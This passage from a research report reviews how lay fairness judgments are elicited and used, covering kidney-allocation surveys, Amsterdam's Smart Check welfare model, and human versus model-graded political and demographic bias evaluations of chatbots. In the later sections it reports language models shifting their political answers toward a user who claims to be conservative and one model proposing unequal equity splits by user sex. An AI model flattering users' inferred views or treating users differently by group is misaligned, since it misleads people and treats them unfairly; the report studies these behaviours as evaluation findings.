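A thousand defendants form 499,500 pairs, too many for people to judge. Jung and colleagues prove that if the sample of judged pairs is large enough, a model that satisfies those judgments will also mostly satisfy judgments about new pairs from the same source. They tried the method with human participants on the COMPAS data.

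Pairwise judgments can favour one fairness criterion over another, which a count of approved inputs cannot do. If a panel says that two defendants with the same record should be treated alike whatever their race, the model can't use the separate cutoffs for each race that equalised odds often requires. The panel might also say that a man with three arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood should be treated like a man with two arrests elsewhere, which would move the model towards more equal rates of flagging. An evaluator who showed only pairs with identical records would miss this second judgment, so the choice of pairs can determine which criterion the judgments favour.

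### Inferring what lies behind a fairness rating

When a donor kidney becomes available in the United States, transplant centres accept or decline it for patients on a ranked list. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts whether a centre will accept a particular kidney for a particular patient. To learn which fairness criteria the public cares about, they asked people for fairness ratings and inferred the criteria from those ratings, rather than asking people to choose one.

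The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific, a website for survey participants, and used the answers of 75. Each person saw ten tables, each describing one donor and ten possible recipients. The tables listed each recipient's age, race, sex, expected survival after a transplant, distance from the transplant centre, the model's prediction and the surgeon's decision. Participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger, female and male, and black and other recipients.

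The method for finding the criteria has four steps.

1. For each table, a program calculates the gap between two groups on six criteria. It counts a predicted chance of at least 50 per cent as a prediction of acceptance, and treats the surgeon's decision as the true outcome, because a patient's actual outcome takes years to record.
2. The method assumes that a rater multiplies each gap by a weight and adds up the results: ψ = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₆φ₆. Here φ₁ to φ₆ are the gaps, which lie between −1 and 1, and the weights β₁ to β₆ are positive or zero and add up to 1.
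3. It converts the total into a rating. A total within one seventh of zero corresponds to a 7, a total between one and two sevenths from zero to a 6, and so on. It also allows for some random variation, since people are unsure of their own preferences.
4. The program starts with random weights, compares the ratings they imply with the ratings people gave, and adjusts the weights repeatedly to shrink the average squared difference.

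One published table, for example, lists three women and seven men, and a woman received the kidney. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the table.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts acceptance (demographic parity) | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
| Model agrees with the surgeon (accuracy equality) | 33% | 14% | 19 points |
| Model predicts acceptance when the surgeon declined (false positive rate) | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
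| Surgeon accepted when the model predicted it (predictive parity) | 33% | 0% | 33 points |
| Model predicts acceptance when the surgeon accepted (equal opportunity) | 100% | No cases | Unknown |

The program repeated the procedure for each kind of group and found these weights:

| | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
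| Demographic parity | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Predictive parity | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy equality, meaning equal accuracy in each group, received the most weight every time. With the gender weights, the gaps in the example add up to about 16 points, just over one seventh, which corresponds to a rating of 6. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public sees the model as reasonably fair. The model's equal opportunity gaps were large, up to about 50 points for age and 46 for gender, but they hardly mattered because that criterion had almost no weight.

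### What the kidney method assumes about raters

The method assumes that people can work out six gaps, at least roughly, from a table of ten patients. This is doubtful, because many participants in the comprehension surveys struggled to apply a single criterion even after researchers had explained it. The method also assumes that nothing else affects a rating. If someone thought it unfair to offer a kidney to a patient 230 miles away, or to a patient unlikely to live long, the method would still interpret their ratings as preferences among the six criteria.

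Because the method adds positive and negative gaps together, they can cancel out. If one criterion favours women by 20 points and another, with the same weight, favours men by 20 points, the total is zero and the method predicts a rating of 7, even though a participant might think the model was unfair on both criteria.

The low weight on equal opportunity is particularly doubtful, because people may care a great deal about it and have had no way of showing it in their ratings. In the formulas that Telukunta and colleagues give, equal opportunity is the same criterion as equal false negative rates with the sign reversed, since a model that identifies 70 per cent of the accepted patients misses the other 30 per cent. The two gaps therefore offset each other in the total, and only the difference between the two weights can be estimated from people's ratings. Many tables also contained very little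 information about either criterion. When only one of ten patients received the kidney, one of the two groups had no accepted patient to compare.

The leading criteria are also hard to separate. In a group where nobody received the kidney, the model's accuracy is 100 per cent minus its false positive rate. When the program started from equal weights instead of random ones, it did not converge as the researchers wanted.

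*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a tool that American surgeons have used since January 2023. The tool predicts how long a patient would wait for another kidney offer and how likely the patient is to die before then. The researchers reduced the list to three criteria, which extend demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration to predictions of this kind. For race, the weights were 0.14, 0.44 and 0.42. For gender and age, they were all between 0.27 and 0.40, close to the 0.33 each would have if people had no preference.

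The result for race does little to settle the original dispute. Equalised odds and calibration are the kinds of criteria that ProPublica and Northpointe defended, and a builder who knew that the public weights them at 0.44 and 0.42 would still not know which to sacrifice. The published formula rescales the three gaps in each table so that the largest becomes 0 and the smallest becomes 1, although 0 is supposed to mean fair. This may be a misprint, but rescaling in either direction hides how large the gaps were.

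The second study doesn't independently confirm the first. Both surveys ran on Prolific in December 2023 with 85 recruits and identical demographic figures, so they probably involved the same people.

In the second study's simulations, when every rater cared only about demographic parity, the program gave it a weight of about 0.95, which is close to correct. When the raters were split evenly among three criteria, the criterion with the highest weight changed from one run to the next, so the result for a divided panel can depend on the random starting point.

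The 2025 method estimated the public's ratings as 7 for gender, 7 for race and 1 for age. Older patients have worse prospects after a transplant, and the researchers consider the tool's different predictions for them clinically justified. They advise the organisation that runs the tool to explain this better to the public, not to change the tool. That may be good advice, but it means they treated the low rating for age as a misunderstanding once it conflicted with medical practice. If experts decide which ratings count, lay judgments are not really serving as the evaluation target.

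### Interviews and negotiated criteria

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about a model that predicts the risk of child maltreatment. Participants explored the model's data and predictions on a screen while an interviewer asked what they thought was fair and why. According to *EARN Fairness*, some preferred equalised odds and others demographic parity.

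Interviews suit this subject because they can show which of two very different mistakes worries a person. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a false alarm can bring investigators into the home of a family that has done nothing wrong. A rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't show which of these the rater was worried about. But 12 interviews can't show how common each opinion is, and they leave the builder with a disagreement to resolve.

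*EARN Fairness* (explain, ask, review and negotiate) tries to resolve disagreement over fairness criteria by negotiation. Eighteen people with no background in AI each spent an hour alone with an interactive program that explained eight criteria, using a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. Each person ranked three criteria and said how large a gap they would tolerate. The researchers then formed three teams of six, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and gave each team an hour to agree on a criterion or define a new one. One person missed the team session.

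Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which here meant comparing people with similar savings or jobs. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, including two who could not decide between them. Nobody put demographic parity first. Most people thought some inequality was unavoidable. On average they would accept a gap of about 9 percentage points between two groups, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 30.

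The teams negotiated in different ways. The first voted to eliminate unpopular criteria until it was split three against three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to use conditional statistical parity as the main criterion and counterfactual fairness when somebody complained. The second team insisted on unanimity, but nobody changed their mind after everyone had explained their choices, so it combined conditional statistical parity with both individual criteria. In the third team, two people led a debate, and the side that supported counterfactual fairness persuaded the others to apply it first.

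All three teams reached agreement by keeping more than one criterion. This is an achievement for people who had just learned what the criteria meant, and a rule about which to apply first is more useful than an average rating. But the study did not train a model to meet the agreed criteria. The teams never had to give up a criterion that was incompatible with the others, or reject creditworthy people to satisfy the combination. They also did not settle how large a gap to allow, although one member's limit could be six times another's.

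The researchers calculated how the criteria would have ranked if people's choices had been scored instead of negotiated, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity would have come first with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. However, more people ranked counterfactual fairness first than ranked consistency first, and all three teams included counterfactual fairness in their agreements, while only one included consistency.

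### Letting stakeholders' votes make the decision

In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with an organisation that passes donated food to charities. Its staff had to decide which charity should get each donation, and might favour a nearby one, a large one or one in a poor area. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned a model of each person's priorities. When a donation arrived, each model ranked the charities, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda count, which gives each charity points for its place in each ranking.

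With three charities, a first place might earn two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three people's models rank a shelter first, a school second and a clinic third, while two people's models rank the school first, the clinic second and the shelter third. The shelter gets six points, the school seven and the clinic two. The school wins because no model ranks it last, although most of the models rank the shelter first. Every voting rule has such paradoxes, but this one favours options that few people strongly dislike.

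Lee and colleagues report that participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved food distribution and exposed inconsistencies in how staff had made decisions. The project shows that lay judgments can be built into a working allocation rule, but participants were choosing who should receive food, not how prediction errors should be distributed across groups. Lee and colleagues did not need to choose between predictive parity and equalised odds, because there was no true outcome to predict.

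### Smart Check and the choice of a criterion

The best-documented attempt to build a fair model with public consultation is Smart Check, which Amsterdam began to design in 2019. City staff screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people for investigation and find a larger share of incorrect applications.

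Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials, using an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city's Smart Check model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model's output was only advisory, and one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

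The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and designed tests that the city ran on its own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on several fairness measures. The letters refer to the cells of the four-cell table.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
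|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 35% | 53% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flags that are wrong | c / (a + c) | 40% | 33% | Dutch |
| False positive rate | c / (c + d) | 26% | 44% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | c / (a + b + c + d) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |

As with COMPAS, one model was biased against different groups depending on the measure. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the size of the group. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

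The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but they are related by

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The figures in the table imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7 per cent, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been about 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one, even though the model met the city's definition of fairness.

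### Bias before and after the correction

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model was also biased against men. The city's caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly investigating women and Dutch citizens more often.

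To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data needed investigating. The city could count each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups come to 50. It could then make the opposite adjustment to the people who did not need investigating. The model would no longer learn to associate non-Western nationality with incorrect applications.

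This nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But as the proofs would predict, the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at an even greater disadvantage. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

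### The live pilot

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

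It also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer. One likely cause was too low a cutoff. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while the city's staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. A higher cutoff could have reduced the flags, but Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had reversed.

Chance might explain part of the difference between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, that would be 80 men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean about 98 women, and a difference of 18 people could easily be due to chance. The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the official evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated.

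The two accounts differ on how well the model worked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it hardly improved the chance of finding an incorrect application. Lighthouse also points out that the model had replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no current results from caseworkers to compare it with.

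### What the participation council rejected

A participation council of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups advised Amsterdam on welfare policy. The city presented Smart Check and an analysis of its bias to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

The council opposed the plan for several reasons. The planned model used age, which the council considered discriminatory. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that everyone on the council was against the plan.

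The city removed age and some other variables, took more care over personal data and continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it, and the main body to reject it was the council representing the people it would screen. This fits the finding that people who claim benefits are less willing than others to let AI handle claims. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) nevertheless describes the council's input on the algorithm's design and use as valuable. Both descriptions are true, but at the time the city acted only on the council's design advice.

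The council judged whether the city should use the model at all, but did not rule on whether to equalise the false positive share, the false positive rate or the reliability of flags. City officials chose the criterion. The council's main objections would have applied whichever one they chose, because even a model with no gap between any groups would have searched through everyone's data for a small number of incorrect applications.

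The council was not defending the caseworkers either. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always known about it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, excessive paperwork and its distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who also opposed Smart Check, suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A survey asking the council to choose the fairest version of Smart Check would not have recorded these views.

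### Why the city cancelled it

In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown the project was necessary. He had also warned that correcting the bias against migrants as a group might leave a bias against migrant women, or against those in certain postcodes. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because he could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council accepted the cancellation in April 2024.

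According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city council shared many of the participation council's concerns. But the city continued for more than a year after the participation council gave its advice, and stopped only when the city's own bias test went badly. The participation council's judgment influenced the decision at most indirectly. The project cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

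Cancelling the model did not make the screening fair, because the work went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, with its own biases.

### What a case can establish

Cases like these can reveal problems that a survey would not look for. In Amsterdam, a model passed the city's fairness test on one set of applications and failed it on the next. A panel rating the model before the pilot could not have known this, however well it understood the criteria. But the council's objection led the city to drop age from the model before it screened any live applications, which is a good reason to consult people early.

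It is much harder to tell from these cases whether lay judgments made a system fairer. The city changed the inputs after the council's advice, reweighted the data, and then tested the model on new applicants. It did not also test a version with the original inputs, so nobody can tell how the council's advice affected the errors. The kidney surveys and *EARN Fairness* produced weights and agreements, but no retrained model to test.

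The cases that researchers can study are also unusual. Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once, while Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. A less careful city might consult people only to make a finished model look acceptable. No developer in these projects stood to gain from a higher fairness rating, so the projects provide no evidence about how reliable lay judgments would be once someone was trying to raise the ratings.

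A stronger test would give several panels of benefit recipients the same welfare model and let each panel choose a fairness criterion or reject the model. The city could train one version of the model for each criterion and run every version on new applications without acting on the results. Caseworkers would screen the same applications as usual, and investigators would check a random sample, including people nobody had flagged. The city could then see whether the panels chose the same criterion, whether each version still met its criterion on new applications, and whether the recipients still wanted the version they had picked after seeing whom it flagged.

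## Human ratings of fairness in generated text and images

Amsterdam could at least count the applicants its model had wrongly flagged. There is no such count for a chatbot that explains a political dispute or an image generator that draws a doctor. Evaluators of these systems often rely instead on ratings from people, or from another AI model that stands in for them.

### Why error rates do not carry over

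An evaluator can calculate a model's error rates only after learning what happened to the people it judged. If a user asks a chatbot whether to abolish the death penalty, no later event makes the answer correct or incorrect. The evaluator can't classify such answers as true or false positives or negatives, and so can't apply equalised odds, equal opportunity or predictive parity.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes further obstacles for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Group criteria compare rates within a particular population, such as defendants in one county, but a chatbot serves many populations for many purposes. Removing information to make one use fairer can also make another worse. A lender should perhaps ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant.

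Leaving out sensitive attributes is not possible either, because they appear throughout ordinary text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can no longer guess that she went to Brazil. Even if developers could make two models fair separately, combining them might produce an unfair system, for example when a chatbot writes instructions for an image generator.

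The word "impossibility" overstates the argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that a new framework might avoid the problems, and that they did not measure how far a model could partly satisfy the criteria. They make a good case against certifying a general-purpose model as fair for every use. The case against evaluating one use at a time is much weaker, and they recommend such evaluations. For example, if a court used a language model to predict reoffending, an auditor could compare its predictions with later arrests and calculate the usual error rates.

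### Whether pictures should match the world

Demographic parity is easier to apply to generated text and images than the other criteria because it does not require a true outcome. But an evaluator still has to decide what each group's share should be. Anthis and colleagues mention searches for "CEO", where it is an open question whether the results should show men and women in equal numbers or match the proportions among chief executives where the user lives.

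Suppose 30 per cent of those chief executives are women, and an image generator draws 100 of them. It can draw 30 women to match the occupation or 50 to show the sexes equally. If s is the share of women in the pictures, then

|s − 0.30| + |s − 0.50| ≥ 0.20.

The distances from the two targets always add up to at least 20 percentage points, so drawing 40 women only divides the disparity between them. As with error rates, the conflict disappears if the groups are equal to begin with, but here a better model can't resolve it. Even an image generator with perfect information about the world would have to draw some number of women, and no number meets both targets.

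In February 2024, Google's Gemini model generated images of people of varied race and sex even when users asked for historical soldiers and politicians who were almost all men of European descent. The public objected, and few people would defend equal representation in those images. It is harder to distinguish such cases from those where groups should get the same treatment.

### When treating groups differently is correct

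In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness tests for language models usually penalise any difference in how a model treats groups, even when a good answer should recognise a difference between them. They reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model would treat all groups alike.

Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may limit its search to Reform Jews, and an employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the correct answer treats the groups the same. Two scores summarise the results:

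difference awareness = correct choices of a group / all questions where the groups differ

contextual awareness = correct choices of a group / (correct choices of a group + choices of a group where there is no difference)

Suppose a model chooses the correct group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly chooses a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where they don't. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero.

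Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that scored highest on popular fairness benchmarks, at 0.95 or above, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructing models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Instructing models to pay more attention to differences led them to also find differences where there were none.

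*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. When the researchers had ten models first identify any relevant difference and then decide what followed from it, the models did significantly better on four benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Lay opinions are relevant to a question of value, such as whether a guest at a costume party should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet, but they are no reason to change the answer to a question of fact, such as what American employment law allows. The researchers supplied the values in this test themselves, and they advise anyone with different values to choose different questions.

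The user who asks for a picture of a chief executive has not said whether it should show the world as it is or as it ought to be, so the request is neither kind of question. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the user a choice in such cases. Google Translate, for example, offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that does not specify the doctor's sex.

### Asking people which answers are slanted

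The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used people's ratings as their measure of political bias in AI answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says that they chose the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

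Political slant is about fairness to viewpoints rather than demographic groups, but there is no correct answer to measure it against either. Hall has said that contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer, so researchers can only compare answers with each other.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. Participants perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

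The parties therefore agreed more about the direction of the slant than about its size. Hall's later Free Systems article, *AI's Political Architecture*, describes another round of ratings from late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than others did, and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models. Agreement that includes people the slant would favour is better evidence than agreement among its critics alone. But it is still agreement among Americans, whose idea of the political centre may differ from that of people elsewhere.

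When the researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance, participants saw less slant, trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model. The effect on perceived slant was largest among Republicans. In the later survey, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. This correlation could partly reflect general approval, since someone who likes an answer may rate it as both good and neutral. The experiment with instructions is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the answers.

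Having people read full answers also avoids a weakness of political quizzes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a quiz that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced answer, so it may create the slant it appears to measure. In that study, a model that could answer freely gave several perspectives on all 84 prompts. Quiz results also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default on three standard instruments but moved to the right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

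### Comparing answers to different users

Another approach is to vary the user's identity and see whether the model's answer changes. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, wrote a program that searches for realistic questions that models answer differently depending on the user's sex, race or religion. In one case, a company's co-founder asked for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. The model Grok 4 proposed giving the user 40 per cent when he was a man, but an equal split when the user was a woman.

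A second model, GPT-5 mini, judges the answers. It scores the strength of the bias from 1 to 5, and also scores how relevant the difference is to the question and how openly the answer acknowledges it. The program combines these into

score = bias × (6 − relevance) / 5 × (6 − acknowledgment) / 5,

and reduces the result if the difference arises because the model refused to answer one of the users. A bias of 4 that is irrelevant and unacknowledged (1 on both scales) keeps its full score of 4. If the difference is highly relevant, as it might be in medical advice, the score falls to 0.8. The formula thus makes room for the legitimate differences that Wang and colleagues describe, but the judge has to recognise them.

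To check the judge, Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people online. Each participant rated 15 sets of answers, which the researchers had summarised because the originals were often a page long. One set contained two identical summaries, and 26 participants rated them as different. The researchers excluded those participants and two others whose ratings hardly varied.

The remaining 47 still disagreed considerably. When several people rated the same set, the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.8 points on the five-point scale. The judge's ratings differed from a person's about as much as two people's ratings differed from each other, and people's bias ratings tended to rise with the judge's. But people used the middle of the scale more than the judge did, perhaps because the summaries had removed differences in tone.

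### How laboratories grade their own models

Hall considers large surveys too expensive to run regularly. Companies need to test every new model, and their published evaluations mostly use AI models as graders.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions of each topic from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers for dismissal of the user's view, escalation of the user's language, personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than earlier models, and estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

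OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had created to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. It reports no comparison with ratings from the public. The check is useful for developers because it shows whether the grader applies OpenAI's standard, but it does not show whether liberals and conservatives would find the answers fair.

The following month, Anthropic published a different test, which gives a model pairs of prompts from opposing political positions and compares the quality of the two answers. *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse) reports 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The test also measures whether answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often a model refuses. Refusals need their own score because a model that refused both prompts would treat the two sides equally without helping either.

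The main grader is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a check, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down. Comparing the two graders can show that their standards differ, but not which standard people share.

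Anthropic admitted that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Fortune (2025) connects the release of Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI", so the company had political as well as scientific reasons to publish a good result. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding answers it considers neutral. If training and grading rely on the same mistaken idea of neutrality, training Claude further toward that idea will raise its score.

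On Anthropic's test, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 97 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 95 and Sonnet 4.5 with 94. Americans in the surveys also found Google's models the least slanted. This suggests the two methods measure some of the same things, and that Claude is not simply biased towards its own answers.

To test whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, OpenAI generated answers to the same request from users with different names, such as John and Amanda. It asked GPT-4o whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype, and compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of human raters. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports that the two agreed more than 90 per cent of the time about gender, but less often about race and ethnicity. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 still includes an evaluation of this kind, which OpenAI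 calls first-person fairness.

Agreement of 90 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters found a stereotype. If two raters each reported a stereotype in 5 per cent of cases at random, they would agree about 90 per cent of the time, because both would usually report nothing. The lower agreement on race also matters because it makes GPT-4o a less reliable substitute for people on race, where it found fewer harmful stereotypes than it did on gender.

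### Whether a model can stand in for the raters

Three other papers compared model scores with human ratings in more detail. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested model judges on pairs of answers about international conflicts. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had a panel of three models rate how far answers leaned left or right. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) examined whether answers to different users varied in technicality and helpfulness.

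| Study | Human raters | Outputs rated | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 47 online participants | 352 sets of summarised answers | About as close as one person to another |
| *Poli-Bias* | Two master's students in language processing | 50 pairs of answers | Weighted kappa of 0.69 on one half, 0.24 on the half selected for disagreement |
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory | 100 answers | Correlation of 0.63 |
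| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | Four of the researchers and one other person | 198 answers | Correlations of 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. On the half of *Poli-Bias* selected for disagreement, the two students had a kappa of 0.67 with each other, while Claude's kappa with them was only 0.24. So the students could judge these cases fairly consistently, on some basis that Claude's ratings did not capture. The choice of judge also changed the scores. Claude scored 0.30 points lower than the students on each dimension, and another model, GLM-4.7, scored 0.55 points higher.

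Three of the four comparisons used researchers, their colleagues or specialist students as raters. Their ratings can show whether a model follows instructions, but they are not lay fairness judgments. In the fourth, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared model grades with the public's ratings and found that they often differed.

Model judges may also make errors that favour one side. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. A grader with this weakness could score a far-right answer as more neutral than an equally extreme left-wing one.

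Evaluators can try to correct a model's scores when they differ consistently from people's. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical framework for relating model scores to human ones. An evaluator could survey a small panel of people, estimate how the model's scores differ from theirs, and adjust the model's remaining scores. But the evaluator would need to check the correction whenever the topics or models changed, and the corrected scores would estimate whichever summary of human opinion the evaluator chose.

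### What a majority label loses

That summary is usually an average or a majority vote. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4's ratings correlated better with the average human rating than the median human rater's did. This is less impressive than it sounds because averaging removes individual raters' quirks, which makes an average easier to match than one person's ratings. Averaging also removes sincere differences of opinion, so even a model that matched the average perfectly would not reproduce them.

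DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to keep these differences. In one part, more than 100 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot for several kinds of harm, including unfair bias. The dataset records every rating along with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Many of the same researchers applied the approach to 1,000 prompts for image generators in DIVE, a 2025 dataset, and found that demographic groups differed in which images they considered harmful.

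A made-up example shows why such records matter. Suppose 100 people rate two chatbot answers about Islam, and 20 of the raters are Muslim.

| | Muslim raters who find it biased | Other raters who find it biased | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 25 of 100 | Not biased |
| Answer 2 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 25 of 100 | Not biased |

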